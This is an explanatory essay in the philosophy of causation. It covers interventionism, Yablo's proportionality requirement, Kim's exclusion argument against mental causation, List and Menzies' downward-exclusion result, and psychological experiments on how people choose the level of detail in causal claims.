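# Interventionist causation and proportionality: which level of description gives the cause, and can goals be causes of behaviour?

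## What does it mean to say that one thing causes another, and why does the level of description matter?

Interventionism is the theory that one thing causes another if changing the first, in the right way, would change the second. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed its best-known versions. Proportionality, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992, is the further requirement that the best cause to cite has just enough detail for its effect. Philosophers use the two ideas together to ask which level of description gives the cause of an event. When an animal walks to its bowl, a physiologist can cite the firing of certain neurons, and the animal's owner can cite its desire for food. If both are right, it is unclear whether the desire did anything that the neurons had not already done.

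In Yablo's own, simpler example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. Did she peck because the target was red, or because it was scarlet? The target was both. Woodward, who retells the case in a 2021 blog post, *Proportionality*, agrees with Yablo that "red" is the better answer, because "scarlet" leaves out the fact that Sophie would also have pecked at other shades of red. This is a philosopher's intuition about an imaginary bird, and Woodward knew of no experiment that had presented the two answers to ordinary people. To get beyond intuition, we need an account of what each answer means.

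### Variables and interventions

Interventionists treat causation as a relation between variables, which are features that can take different values. In Sophie's case the effect variable, PECK, has the values *peck* and *not peck*. The cause variable could be RED, with the values *red* and *not red*, or SCARLET, with the values *scarlet* and *not scarlet*, or a much finer variable with a separate value for every shade. A level of description here is a choice of variables. Describing the cause as a variable makes its alternatives explicit, since RED includes the value *not red*, which the ordinary sentence "The red colour caused the peck" leaves out.

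The idea that causes are handles for changing their effects is familiar to anyone who runs experiments. Cook and Campbell, in a 1979 textbook that Woodward quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, wrote that causation implies that "by varying one factor I can make another vary." Correlation implies no such thing. A low barometer reading often comes before a storm, because falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. Push the needle down by hand and the weather stays as it was. Pearl writes do(X = x) for *setting* X to the value x, as opposed to *observing* that X has that value. In his notation:

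- P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)
- P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

Not every way of pushing the needle will do, however. An experimenter might look up the air pressure first and set the needle to match, in which case needle and storm stay correlated although the needle still causes nothing. Or a doctor might hand out a useless drug to patients who then recover because the act of treatment has a placebo effect. The doctor controls who takes the drug, and taking it goes along with recovery, but the drug does not cause the recovery. Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes such cases. A change I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

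1. I alone fixes the value of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the doctor's treatment does.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X, as the air pressure does when the experimenter consults it.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for those on the path from I through X to Y.

Swapping Sophie's scarlet card for a blue one is an intervention on the card's colour, unless someone rattles a tin of grain during the swap, since the noise alone might start or stop the pecking.

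None of the conditions refers to human beings, so for Woodward any process that meets them counts as an intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Some earlier theories did refer to people. Peter Menzies and Huw Price, writing in 1993, defined a cause as an effective means by which a free agent could bring about the effect, and then had to explain how friction between continental plates could cause an earthquake. Woodward's conditions use the word "cause", so they cannot define causation without already relying on the concept. Woodward accepts this circularity but denies that it is vicious. To check that I is an intervention, one has to know how I relates to X and to the other causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y. If one had to know that too, no one could learn anything new about causes from an experiment. This reply should satisfy someone who wants to sort true causal claims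 from false ones, but it does not explain what causation consists of.

### A minimal criterion, and what it leaves open

With interventions in hand, Woodward can state a minimal criterion for causation, which he labels (M*):

X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention in B would change the value of Y by changing the value of X.

A variable that meets this criterion is a difference-maker for Y. RED meets it: replace the scarlet card with a blue one, RED goes from *red* to *not red*, and Sophie stops pecking. But the same swap takes SCARLET from *scarlet* to *not scarlet*, so SCARLET meets it too. Replacing the scarlet card with a crimson one would also change SCARLET, and Sophie would go on pecking, but (M*) asks only for *some* intervention that makes a difference, and the blue card supplies it. (Woodward also considers a stricter criterion, (M**), which asks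 the same of *all* interventions that make the change, and which SCARLET fails.)

So (M*) is useful for ruling out variables, but it does not rank those that pass. If Sophie ignores the shape of the card, for example, shape fails the test and colour passes. The ranking problem also arises beyond the pigeon case. A want and the neural activity behind it could both pass, so we need something besides (M*) to choose the level.

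In work from 2003, partly with Christopher Hitchcock, Woodward measures the depth of an explanation by the range of what-if-things-had-been-different questions (w-questions) it answers, such as what Sophie would have done if the card had been blue or crimson. "RED causes PECK," spelled out, gives two dependencies: she pecks if the card is set to red, and she does not if it is set to any other colour. That answers both questions and any other question about the colour of the card. "SCARLET causes PECK," read by the standard of (M*), implies only that some change away from scarlet would stop her. It leaves open what she would do if the card were crimson, and a listener might wrongly conclude that she would ignore it.

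One could object that a complete account of Sophie's nervous system would answer all of these questions and many more, so counting answers favours the most detailed description available. Woodward replies that we should count only the answers an explanation actually displays, not those someone could in principle derive from it.

### How properties at different levels are related

Philosophers call a general property, such as red, a determinable, and a more specific version of it, such as scarlet, a determinate of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains that these labels are relative, since red is a determinable with respect to scarlet but a determinate with respect to colour. Scarlet is a specific way of being red, whereas a red square is red and also has the separate property of being square. According to Yablo, P is a determinate of Q only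 if, necessarily, whatever has P also has Q, and something could have Q without having P. For example, everything scarlet must be red, but a red thing could be crimson.

Minds and brains seem to stand in a similar relation, though it is debatable whether it is the same one. Most physicalists hold that the mental *supervenes* on the physical, meaning that two creatures cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. A stronger version says that whenever a creature has a mental property M, it also has some physical property P such that, necessarily, anything with P has M. P is then the *realizer* of M on that occasion. M can have different realizers on different occasions, even though each of them guarantees M. Pain in an octopus, for example, presumably involves very different tissue from pain in a human being.

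In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies discuss Richard Andersen's research at Caltech. Andersen's group recorded from single neurons in a region of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 percent accuracy, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. The firing rates are averages, and very different sequences of firing can produce the same average. Each of those sequences could realize the same intention, such as the intention to reach for the fruit on the left.

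Yablo thinks that the intention is related to its realizer just as red is related to scarlet. List and Menzies prefer not to assume this, because a determinate (scarlet) guarantees its determinable (red) in every possible world, while many physicalists think that the mind depends on the brain only as a contingent fact about worlds like ours.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The choice between red and scarlet bears on whether mental properties can cause anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that a mental property causes nothing if it is not identical to a physical one.

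Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* illustrates the intuition behind the argument with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel. A twelve-year-old boy stands in a cupola at dawn, pointing at the town and giving orders, and windows light up, the courthouse clock booms and the sun rises. Nobody thinks the boy makes the clock boom. Its cogwheels had already guaranteed that it would, so his pointing adds nothing. But the state of his brain had also already guaranteed that his finger would move, so his decision to point seems to add nothing either.

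Kim turns this into a proof by contradiction. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct it at length with the premises made explicit, and List and Menzies give a brief version. For an animal that moves because it wants food, the steps are these:

1. Suppose that the want, M, causes the movement, B.
2. The mental supervenes on the physical, so some neural state P realizes M on this occasion.
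3. B is a physical event, and any physical event that has a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time. (Kim calls this the causal closure of the physical domain.) The obvious candidate is P, which is sufficient for B.
4. M is not identical to P, because other neural states could have realized the same want.
5. M and P do not overdetermine B, as two marksmen who fire at once overdetermine a death. Either marksman could have fired without the other, but P cannot occur without M.
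6. If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, except in cases of overdetermination. This is the exclusion principle.
7. Therefore M does not cause B, which contradicts step 1.

The argument applies to mental effects as well as bodily movement. Kim holds that one mental state can cause another only by causing the physical state that realizes the second, so the same steps apply when one belief leads to the next. In Kim (2005), *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, perception, memory, reasoning and acting on a decision are all at stake, because they all require mental causes. Kim's target is non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties supervene on physical ones without being identical to them. He thinks its defenders must give up either the "non-reductive" part or mental causation.

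One can also read the argument as a puzzle with no preferred solution. *Exclusion Again* (Bennett 2007) lists five claims that cannot all be true: mental properties are distinct from physical ones; every physical occurrence has a sufficient physical cause; mental events sometimes cause physical ones; the effects of mental events are not overdetermined in the way a death by firing squad is; and no effect has more than one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined. Kim's opponents can choose which claim to drop, and Bennett drops the last.

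We have good reason to suspect that one of the argument's premises is false, because nothing in the argument is specific to minds. Hearts, hurricanes and tectonic plates also have properties that many different arrangements of particles could realize. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) raises the worry that, under the exclusion principle, each level loses its causal powers to the level below, until only fundamental physics has any. If physics has no bottom level, then nothing causes anything. Block concludes that the principle is false, since we know that cancer sometimes causes death but don't know whether there is a bottom level. This is a persuasive reason to reject the principle, but it does not explain *why* the principle is false.

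Scarlet is sufficient for Sophie's peck, and red is a distinct property that supervenes on scarlet, so the exclusion principle implies that the target's redness played no causal role. Yablo finds this absurd because he holds that determinables and their determinates do not compete for causal influence. List and Menzies go further and argue that the higher-level cause sometimes excludes the lower-level one. RED and SCARLET both satisfy (M*), so by that standard neither excludes the other.

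Kim's answer to that last point is that causation is the effective production or generation of one event by another, which he considers a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence, and that the problem of mental causation concerns this stronger relation. Someone who agrees can grant that changing a want would change behaviour and still deny that the want produces anything. An interventionist thinks that once we know what would happen to the behaviour under every intervention on the want, there is no further causal question about the two.

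## When is a cause neither too specific nor too general for its effect?

RED and SCARLET both pass Woodward's test for being a cause, so if "red" is the better answer, something beyond that test has to make it better. Yablo, the philosopher of science Michael Strevens and Woodward have each tried to define the right amount of detail. Their definitions are easier to compare on a case with numbers in it, and Woodward supplied one in 2008. A platform can hold any weight up to 1,000 kg and collapses under anything heavier. Someone puts a 1,600 kg load on it, and it collapses. Compare three descriptions of the cause:

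- a load of 1,600 kg
- a load of more than 1,000 kg
- a load of more than 500 kg

All three are true of the load. Intuitively, though, "1,600 kg" includes more detail than the collapse required, and "more than 500 kg" includes too little. A good definition should pick "more than 1,000 kg" as the cause.

A proposed cause can also include too much by taking in irrelevant events. Harbecke (2021), in *Causal Proportionality as an Ontic and Epistemic Concept*, gives the example of a hand that knocks over a wine glass. The state of the whole universe at that moment was sufficient for the glass to fall, but it includes irrelevant events such as a concert in Tokyo. Harbecke calls this a failure of *horizontal* proportionality and argues that horizontal proportionality is logically independent of the *vertical* kind, which concerns how finely we describe what happens in one place at one time. Red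 and scarlet differ vertically, and so do a want and the neural state that realizes it.

### Enough and required

Yablo's definition, in the version he published in 1997, depends on the idea of screening off. One event c screens off another event c* from an effect e if, had c occurred without c*, e would still have occurred. Suppose Suzy screams while throwing a rock at a window. The throw screens off the scream, because the window would have broken if she had thrown the rock in silence. Yablo then compares a cause with its own determinates and determinables, which are the more specific and more general versions of it:

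- c is *enough* for e if c screens off all of its determinates from e.
- c is *required* for e if none of its determinables screens c off from e.
- c is *proportional* to e if it is both enough and required.

(Yablo's 1992 article has two further conditions, but they seem to be redundant, according to Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the competing definitions.)

"1,600 kg" is too specific. If the load had weighed more than 1,000 kg but not exactly 1,600, the platform would still have collapsed. The determinable "more than 1,000 kg" therefore screens off the exact weight, and the exact weight is not required. "More than 500 kg" is too general. If the load had weighed more than 500 kg but not more than 1,000, the platform would have held, so "more than 500 kg" fails to screen off its determinate "more than 1,000 kg" and is not enough. "More than 1,000 kg" is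 enough, because it screens off every exact weight in its range, and it is required, because any broader range would include some weights that the platform can bear.

Yablo can use the same test to answer Kim. Suppose a headache makes someone wince, and would have made them wince even if a slightly different brain state had realized the headache. Then the headache screens off the brain state from the wince, just as "more than 1,000 kg" screens off "1,600 kg".

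A cause should be compared only with more and less specific versions of itself, because comparing it with every other candidate would rule out obvious causes. Suppose the load bends a steel beam, and the bent beam brings the platform down. If the beam had bent for some other reason, the platform would have collapsed without the load. The bent beam therefore screens off the load, but it would be silly to conclude that the load was not a cause. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo uses "superproportionality" for the demand that a cause screen off *every* rival candidate and that no rival screen it off. He thinks an argument of Bertrand Russell's relies on this demand. Since there is always some event between a cause and a later effect, superproportionality would imply that nothing causes anything later than itself.

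Yablo also offers what he admits are crude statistics. Let n events at the same place and time compete to be the cause of e, and let any one of them be as likely as not to screen off any other. A candidate survives a given rival with probability 1/4, since it has to screen off the rival (1/2) and the rival has to fail to screen it off (1/2). The probability that every candidate is eliminated is then

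(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

which is 56 percent for two candidates and 98 percent for five. (The formula treats the eliminations as independent, which is not quite right, because two candidates cannot both survive. With two candidates the correct figure is 50 percent, and with more the error is small.)

Restricting the comparison to determinates and determinables removes this problem only if c must do more than guarantee d to be a determinate of d. A load of more than 1,000 kg guarantees that *either* the load is more than 1,000 kg *or* the beam bends. If guaranteeing were enough, this either-or event would be a determinable of the load. Had it occurred without the heavy load, the beam would have bent and the platform would have collapsed, so it would screen off the load, and we would again have to say that the load was not required. Rubenstein, who makes this point with a thrown rock, suggests a stricter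 rule, on which two events stand in the relation only if they involve the same object at the same time and one involves a more specific property than the other. This rule works for weights and colours, but it doesn't cover the case where Fred coughs and annoys a conductor whom anyone's cough would have annoyed, because "Fred coughed" and "someone coughed" differ in the person and not in the property.

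### The most general sufficient condition

Strevens reaches the same answer about the platform more simply. His 2004 and 2008 work, without using the word "proportionality", takes the right cause to be the most general condition that is still sufficient for the effect. In Yablo's vocabulary, a proportional cause is one that is causally sufficient for its effect but would stop being sufficient if we replaced it with any of its determinables.

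We can find the right level of description by starting with the most specific one, a load of 1,600 kg, and making it gradually less specific. A load of more than 1,400 kg still guarantees the collapse, and so does a load of more than 1,000 kg. A load of more than 900 kg does not, so we stop at "more than 1,000 kg".

Because sufficiency can rest on physical laws, this definition can be applied without settling what would have happened if the load had been over 1,000 kg but not over 1,600 kg. It must still restrict what counts as a more general version of the cause, since "a heavy load or a bent beam" is also sufficient for the collapse. Laura Franklin-Hall has developed a related account in which the best cause balances how abstract it is, roughly the range of possible situations in which it occurs, against how robust it makes the effect.

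### Matching the values of two variables

As in the pigeon case, Woodward asks which *variable* we should use, rather than comparing a cause with its determinates. His condition (P), from 2010, requires a pattern of dependence in which different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. We should describe the cause in enough detail to tell when each value of the effect would occur, but without distinguishing between states of the cause that lead to the same effect.

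Rubenstein separates three virtues in this. An equation linking the two variables is *accurate* if what it implies about the situations it covers is true, *exhaustive* if it covers all the relevant situations, and *parsimonious* if different values of the cause never give the same value of the effect. The effect variable here has two values, *collapse* and *no collapse*, and we can describe the weight in at least four ways:

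| Values of the cause variable | Accurate? | Exhaustive? | Parsimonious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1,000 kg / not more than 1,000 kg | yes | yes | yes |
| 1,600 kg / 800 kg | yes | no | yes |
| 1,600 kg / any other weight | no | yes | yes |
| a separate value for every weight | yes | yes | no |

The variable in the second row gives the correct result for two loads but has no value for a load of 1,200 kg. The one in the third row is the counterpart of SCARLET. It passes (M*) because *some* change away from 1,600 kg would prevent the collapse, but taken as a full account of when the platform falls, it falsely implies that the platform would hold at 1,200 kg. The variable in the last row supports only true answers, but it distinguishes 1,200 kg from 1,600 kg, even though the platform falls under either load. Only the first variable satisfies (P) completely. The others satisfy it to some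 extent, so proportionality for Woodward is a matter of degree.

List and Menzies have a simpler definition of the same general type, on which the effect must be present in relevantly similar situations where the cause is present and absent in those where it is absent. As with Woodward's definition, a lot depends on which situations are relevant. The platform would collapse under a 1 kg load if the load were a bomb, but we don't want that to refute the claim that it collapses only under more than 1,000 kg. We also can't just consider what would in fact have happened otherwise. Suppose the 1,600 kg crate was the only one the crew had, so that the platform would otherwise have been empty. Then the platform would have held if the load had not been 1,600 kg, and the exact weight looks perfectly matched to the collapse. To conclude that 1,600 kg is too specific, we have to count a 1,200 kg load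 as relevant even though there was never going to be one. Rubenstein, who raises both difficulties, thinks relevance is hard to spell out, and it does seem to be where these definitions rely most on the intuitions they are meant to explain.

Christopher Hitchcock, Woodward's co-author on the 2003 work about explanatory depth, doubts that the exact weight is a defect in the first place. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a comment on Woodward's 2021 book, uses a picture hook that holds 20 pounds and a picture that weighs 32, but the structure is the same. For the platform, his explanation would be:

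1. W = 1,600 (the actual weight)
2. C = g(W), where g(W) = 1 if W is more than 1,000, and 0 otherwise
3. Therefore C = 1 (the platform collapses)

The first line describes what happened, and the second describes how collapse depends on weight. Together they fully specify the threshold, even though the cause they cite is "1,600 kg". Hitchcock suspects that philosophers prefer "more than 1,000 kg" only because, in sentences of the form "C caused E", one phrase has to convey both what happened and how the effect depends on the cause.

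He adds that the exact weight is the more useful variable. Someone with a heavy picture may also want to know what it will cost to ship, whether they can lift it and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. "More than 20 pounds" suits only one effect and doesn't answer these questions. Woodward concedes nearly all of this in his reply. He agrees that the exact weight plus a rule captures the dependence just as well, and that a model with several effects may need a finer variable than any one of them does. He later gave up the parsimony requirement, partly because of objections that belong with the counterexamples to proportionality. He still thinks there is a question about how much detail an effect requires, and that the answer is often less than we could supply.

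Whether a cause is too specific always depends on the effect, or group of effects, in question. A weight of 1,600 kg is too specific as a cause of whether the platform collapses, but it may be exactly right as a cause of how loud the crash is.

### True, explanatory or merely less misleading

Suppose the site manager writes in her report that the 1,600 kg load caused the collapse. By every definition from Yablo's to (P), her sentence is faulty in some way, but the definitions don't settle whether it is false, true but less explanatory than it could be, or true but misleading.

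Strevens, and List and Menzies, hold that only the proportional claim is true. Rubenstein describes this view as often discussed and rarely endorsed, though David Papineau and Lei Zhong also defend it. Strevens bases it on the meaning of causal claims. He takes them to assert that one thing explains another, so something that doesn't explain an effect is not its cause. This view has the largest consequences for Kim's argument. If a neural state is too specific to cause a movement, then the want and the neural state are not two causes of it, and we need not worry about overdetermination.

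If the 1,600 kg load is not a cause of the collapse, we can borrow a distinction from Yablo to describe its role. An overly specific event, like this load, is "causally sufficient" for the effect, and an overly general one is "causally relevant" to it. But then it becomes less clear what is in dispute, since everyone agrees that 1,600 kg guaranteed the collapse and that a lighter load would have been enough. As Rubenstein points out, whether to reserve the word "cause" for proportional events is a substantive question only if we have some independent understanding of causation, perhaps through its links to explanation or moral responsibility. Responsibility does not help much here, since we would blame whoever loaded the platform under either description.

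Philosophers often take Yablo to hold that only proportional causal claims are true, but Rubenstein considers this a mistake. In 1992 Yablo denied that proportionality is necessary for causation, and wrote that "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred". In 2003 he wrote that we should weigh proportionality against naturalness and sometimes accept less of one for more of the other, where natural properties mark real similarities between things. According to Woodward, Yablo does think that "scarlet caused the peck" is false in Sophie's case, but it doesn't follow that every disproportionate claim is false. The mistake is understandable, because *Superproportionality* states the principle as "c causes e only if", which makes proportionality a necessary condition. Yet Yablo introduces the principle there as something we want "as far as possible", and concludes only that the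 headache is a "better candidate for the role of cause" than the brain state. Most of what he wrote fits a comparative principle better than a strict one.

Woodward and Brad Weslake hold that the manager's sentence is true but explains less than it could. The 1,600 kg load meets (M*), so it is a cause, but calling the cause "more than 1,000 kg" gives more information about when platforms like this one fall. In *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation* (2013), Weslake accepts that if counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation, and omissions can be causes, events have far more causes than common sense recognizes. We then need a way to rank them as explanations, and proportionality helps provide one.

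Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit suggested an older and stricter view of this kind in 1988. They thought that Fred's cough caused the conductor's annoyance, but that the general fact that *someone* coughed explains it. On their view, what explains an event need not be what caused it. Woodward does not separate causes from explanations in this way, since he holds that every true causal claim explains something.

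Thomas Bontly and Cei Maslen think the fault lies in what the sentence suggests. Bontly (2005) appeals to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If the manager mentions 1,600 kg, her readers will assume that the figure matters, and may conclude that 1,200 kg would have been safe. Her sentence is literally true but has a false implicature, meaning that it suggests something false. Bontly concludes that proportionality concerns how we use causal language, not causation itself, so it cannot be used to defend mental causes against Kim.

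One of Grice's tests supports Bontly against the view that the sentence is false. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. "The 1,600 kg load caused the collapse, though anything over 1,000 would have done it" sounds fine. If the first half were false, the second half should sound like a retraction, but most people probably hear it as a clarification. The test is not decisive, since Woodward and Weslake can also accept the sentence as true.

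Maslen found a weakness in Bontly's account, which assumes that the more specific claim is more informative. "More than 1,000 kg caused it" conveys that any weight over 1,000 kg would have been sufficient, which "1,600 kg caused it" does not. Maslen (2009), in *Proportionality and the Metaphysics of Causation*, considers someone injured by a red bus. "Being hit by a red bus" seems too detailed, "being hit" not detailed enough, and "being hit by a bus" about right. Her 2017 explanation is contrastive. "c caused e" means that c *rather than some alternative* caused e rather than some alternative to e, and a true causal claim can still lead the listener to guess the wrong alternative. For the platform, "1,600 kg rather than 800" is a good contrast, but "1,600 kg rather than 1,200" is a bad one because 1,200 kg would also have been sufficient.

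This handles claims that are too specific but not those that are too general. "More than 500 kg, rather than 500 or less" is a good contrast, because the platform would have held at 500, but the claim sounds wrong, or at least unhelpful. Maslen denies that we have any general preference against claims like this. Someone who thinks "more than 500 kg" is a poor answer must either also use Grice's maxim or accept that the answer fails as an explanation.

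Harbecke argues that whether proportionality is a feature of the world or of explanations depends on our theory of causation and on whether we assume that higher-level causes exist and are distinct from lower-level ones. That seems right about the choice between the first two readings. If causation is whatever satisfies (M*), disproportionate causes are real causes, and proportionality can only grade them. If causation requires more than that, it might require proportionality. Bontly's reading is different because it makes predictions about speakers, some of which psychologists can test.

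### Experiments on ordinary causal judgement

If a causal claim had to be proportional to be true, and people knew this, they should reject the manager's sentence as false. If proportional claims merely explain more, people should accept both sentences and rate the proportional one higher. If the preference comes from conversation, it should change with what the speaker and listener are trying to do.

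In his 2021 blog post, Woodward could name only one relevant set of experiments. Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, asked how people tell a real cause from a coincidental regularity when they have no inborn knowledge about it and cannot hold alternative causes fixed. They found that people still do so systematically. Participants learned about substances of various colours and shapes, some of which made plants bloom, and could sort the substances into broader or narrower groups. Lien and Cheng hypothesised that people settle on the grouping for which the probability of the effect differs most between cases with the cause and cases without it, and then accept a new regularity as causal if it coheres with what they have learned at that level.

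The platform shows why the greatest contrast is close to proportionality. Suppose that loads of 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 kg are equally likely.

| Candidate cause | P(collapse given the cause) | P(collapse without it) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 kg | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| more than 1,000 kg | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| more than 500 kg | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A cause that is too specific raises the value in the middle column, because the effect often happens without it. A cause that is too general lowers the value in the first column. *Proportionality* describes the influence on Lien and Cheng's participants as strong, although Lien and Cheng do not use the word "proportionality". The experiments are good evidence that people look for causes at a suitable level of generality, but they were not designed to test whether people regard a claim at the wrong level as false.

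The philosopher David Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who have since studied this question, think of a coarser variable as a compressed version of a finer one. Replacing the exact weight with "more than 1,000 kg or not" is lossless compression with respect to the collapse, because we can predict the collapse equally well from either. But suppose the platform is old, and collapses 90 percent of the time under 1,200 kg and 95 percent under 1,600 kg. The coarser variable is now lossy, because it omits a difference in the probability of the effect. If proportionality favours the variable that conveys the most about the effect, it favours the finer one here.

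In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* (2021), Kinney and Lombrozo doubted that people would agree. In their example, one brand of cigarette is slightly more carcinogenic than the others. A variable that recorded the brand would be more informative about cancer, but someone who wants to avoid cancer should not smoke any brand. Kinney had earlier proposed measuring the value of the extra detail by how much a person would pay to learn it before choosing what to do. A foreman would clear people from under the old platform whether the figure was 90 or 95 percent, so he should pay nothing to find out which it is, although an insurer might pay quite a lot.

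Kinney and Lombrozo then tested versions of this idea on several thousand people:

- In 2022, two experiments in *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression* showed that people's ratings of more and less compressed causal claims depend on how much information the compression loses.
- Three studies with 1,391 participants, which they reported in *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation* (2023), found that people choose the more compressed causal model when everything else is equal, and that they tolerate some loss of information.
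- In *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), they reported six studies with 2,364 participants and a supplementary one with 182. People's preferences matched the prediction that they favour a lossy model only when the missing information would not bear on the decisions they expect to make.

People's preference for compression when nothing is lost suggests that they care about parsimony, the part of (P) that Woodward later dropped. Their tolerance for loss is harder to reconcile with his view that proportionality is useful for our general aims of manipulation and control but does not depend on the interests of particular people. If these results apply to the foreman and the insurer, their different interests will lead them to prefer different variables for the same platform.

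*Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2024) examines what listeners infer from the level of detail in a causal claim. It compares "living in a neighborhood with many families with children increases purchases of bicycles" with the same claim about an *affluent* neighbourhood. Someone who adds "affluent" conveys something about bicycle sales and about how much weight they give to affluence when thinking about neighbourhoods. Bontly's account needs this kind of inference, since it depends on the speaker's choice of words as well as on the facts.

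Studies of memory suggest that people also seem to store what they learn in a coarse form when nobody is asking them to explain it, so the preference for coarser causes probably isn't only a matter of polite conversation. In *Learning what matters*, Shin and Gerstenberg had participants work out which objects, differing in shape and colour, made a machine turn on, and predict whether blocks sliding down ramps would cross a finish line. Only some of the features mattered to the outcome. In three experiments of this general type, *Constructing Causal Stories* (2026) found that people systematically forget or misremember details irrelevant to their goal, and that the causal story they settle on affects how they apply their knowledge to new situations.

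Together, the experiments count somewhat against the view that only proportional claims are true. Whether a 1,600 kg load caused a collapse should not depend on what the listener plans to do next, but people's preferences between causal models do depend on such plans. A defender of the view can reply that our plans help to determine which alternative situations are relevant, and therefore which claim is proportional. But then the truth of ordinary causal claims would depend on the interests of whoever is considering them, which is a serious drawback in a theory of what really causes what.

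The data fit both Woodward's account and Bontly's. A claim that leaves out useless detail is both a better explanation and a more considerate thing to say, and Weslake has suggested that we prefer to assert such claims *because* they explain more. One way to separate the accounts would be to ask people to rate "1,600 kg caused it, though anything over 1,000 would have", where the added clause keeps the exact figure from misleading anyone, against "more than 1,000 kg caused it". If people no longer prefer the second sentence, Bontly's explanation is probably sufficient for cases like this one.

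## Can a higher-level cause rule out its own physical basis as a cause?

If only proportional causal claims are true, Kim's exclusion argument can be reversed. A want may then cause a movement, while the neural state that realizes the want is too detailed to be a cause. List and Menzies argue that this usually happens, and they prove exactly when it does.

### Two conditions on a cause

Their definition of difference-making is stricter than Woodward's (M*), which asks only for some change in the cause that would change the effect. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if F meets both of these conditions:

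- Presence condition: G is present in all the closest situations in which F is present.
- Absence condition: G is absent in all the closest situations in which F is absent.

The closest situations are those that most resemble the actual one in the relevant respects. Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures an illness at 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions, since similar patients recover on 150 or 200 mg and stay ill on anything less. The presence condition rules out causes that are too general, such as "above 50 mg", because a patient on 100 mg has taken more than 50 mg and stays ill. The absence condition rules out causes that are too specific, such as "exactly 150 mg", because a patient on 200 mg has not taken exactly 150 mg and recovers anyway.

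For "above 50 mg" to fail, the closest situations must include one in which the patient takes 100 mg, even though the patient actually took 150. David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, which List and Menzies adapt, rules this out. Lewis pictured possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with more similar worlds nearer the centre. "If P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in every P-world (every world where P is true) within the smallest sphere that contains any. Lewis put the actual world alone at the centre because no other world is as similar to it as it is to itself. Since the patient actually took more than 50 mg, the closest world with such a dose is the actual one. The patient recovers in that world, so "above 50 mg" passes. The same would happen whenever F and G are both actually present, so the presence condition would never exclude anything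 that was in fact followed by the effect.

List and Menzies therefore let the innermost sphere contain worlds besides the actual one. They also give two reasons that do not depend on their theory of causation. First, Lewis himself accepted that some differences between worlds do not matter when we assess counterfactuals, so worlds that differ from ours only in those ways should be as close as ours. Second, the claim that Ann's tea would taste sweet if she stirred in sugar does not imply that it would taste sweet if she stirred in sugar and castor oil. Yet if Ann has in fact stirred in both, Lewis's rule makes the inference safe, because the first claim can then be true only if her tea is actually sweet. List and Menzies think the inference is equally bad whether or not she has stirred in both.

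### When the want and the neural state are both causes

Let M be a mental property such as wanting food, N the neural property that realizes it on this occasion, and B a piece of behaviour. Kim's principle implies that if N is *sufficient* for B, then M does not *cause* B. List and Menzies replace it with a principle that uses one notion throughout: M and N are never both difference-makers for B. Their compatibility result states when this revised principle fails. M and N both make a difference to B if and only if:

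1. B is present in all the closest worlds with M.
2. B is absent in all the closest worlds without M.
3. B is absent in all those closest worlds without N that still have M.

Clauses 1 and 2 restate that M makes a difference to B. The proof has to show that, given them, N makes a difference to B exactly when clause 3 holds.

N automatically meets the presence condition. The animal actually has both N and M, so the closest N-worlds and the closest M-worlds all lie in the innermost sphere. Anything with N also has M, so the closest N-worlds are among the closest M-worlds, and by clause 1 they all contain B.

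Each of the closest worlds without N either has M, with a different realizer, or lacks M. If one of them lacks M, no other world without M can be closer, because any world without M also lacks N. That world is therefore among the closest without M, and by clause 2 it does not contain B. N therefore meets the absence condition exactly when B is absent from all the closest worlds without N in which M has a different realizer, as clause 3 says.

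So Kim's principle, even in its revised form, holds for only some systems and is not a truth of logic. When clause 3 fails, B still occurs in some of the closest worlds where M has another realizer, and List and Menzies call the relation between M and B *realization-insensitive*. M is then a cause and N is not, which they call downward exclusion. When clause 3 holds, the relation is *realization-sensitive*, and both are causes. Upward exclusion, in which N is a cause and M is not, is also possible.

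Two pigeons illustrate the two kinds of exclusion. Sophie, who pecks at anything red, is shown a crimson card and pecks. She would still have pecked if the card had been another shade of red, so crimson fails the absence condition and red is the cause. A second pigeon, which has learned to peck only at crimson, is shown the same card and also pecks. For this bird, crimson meets both conditions, while red fails the presence condition because the bird would ignore a scarlet card.

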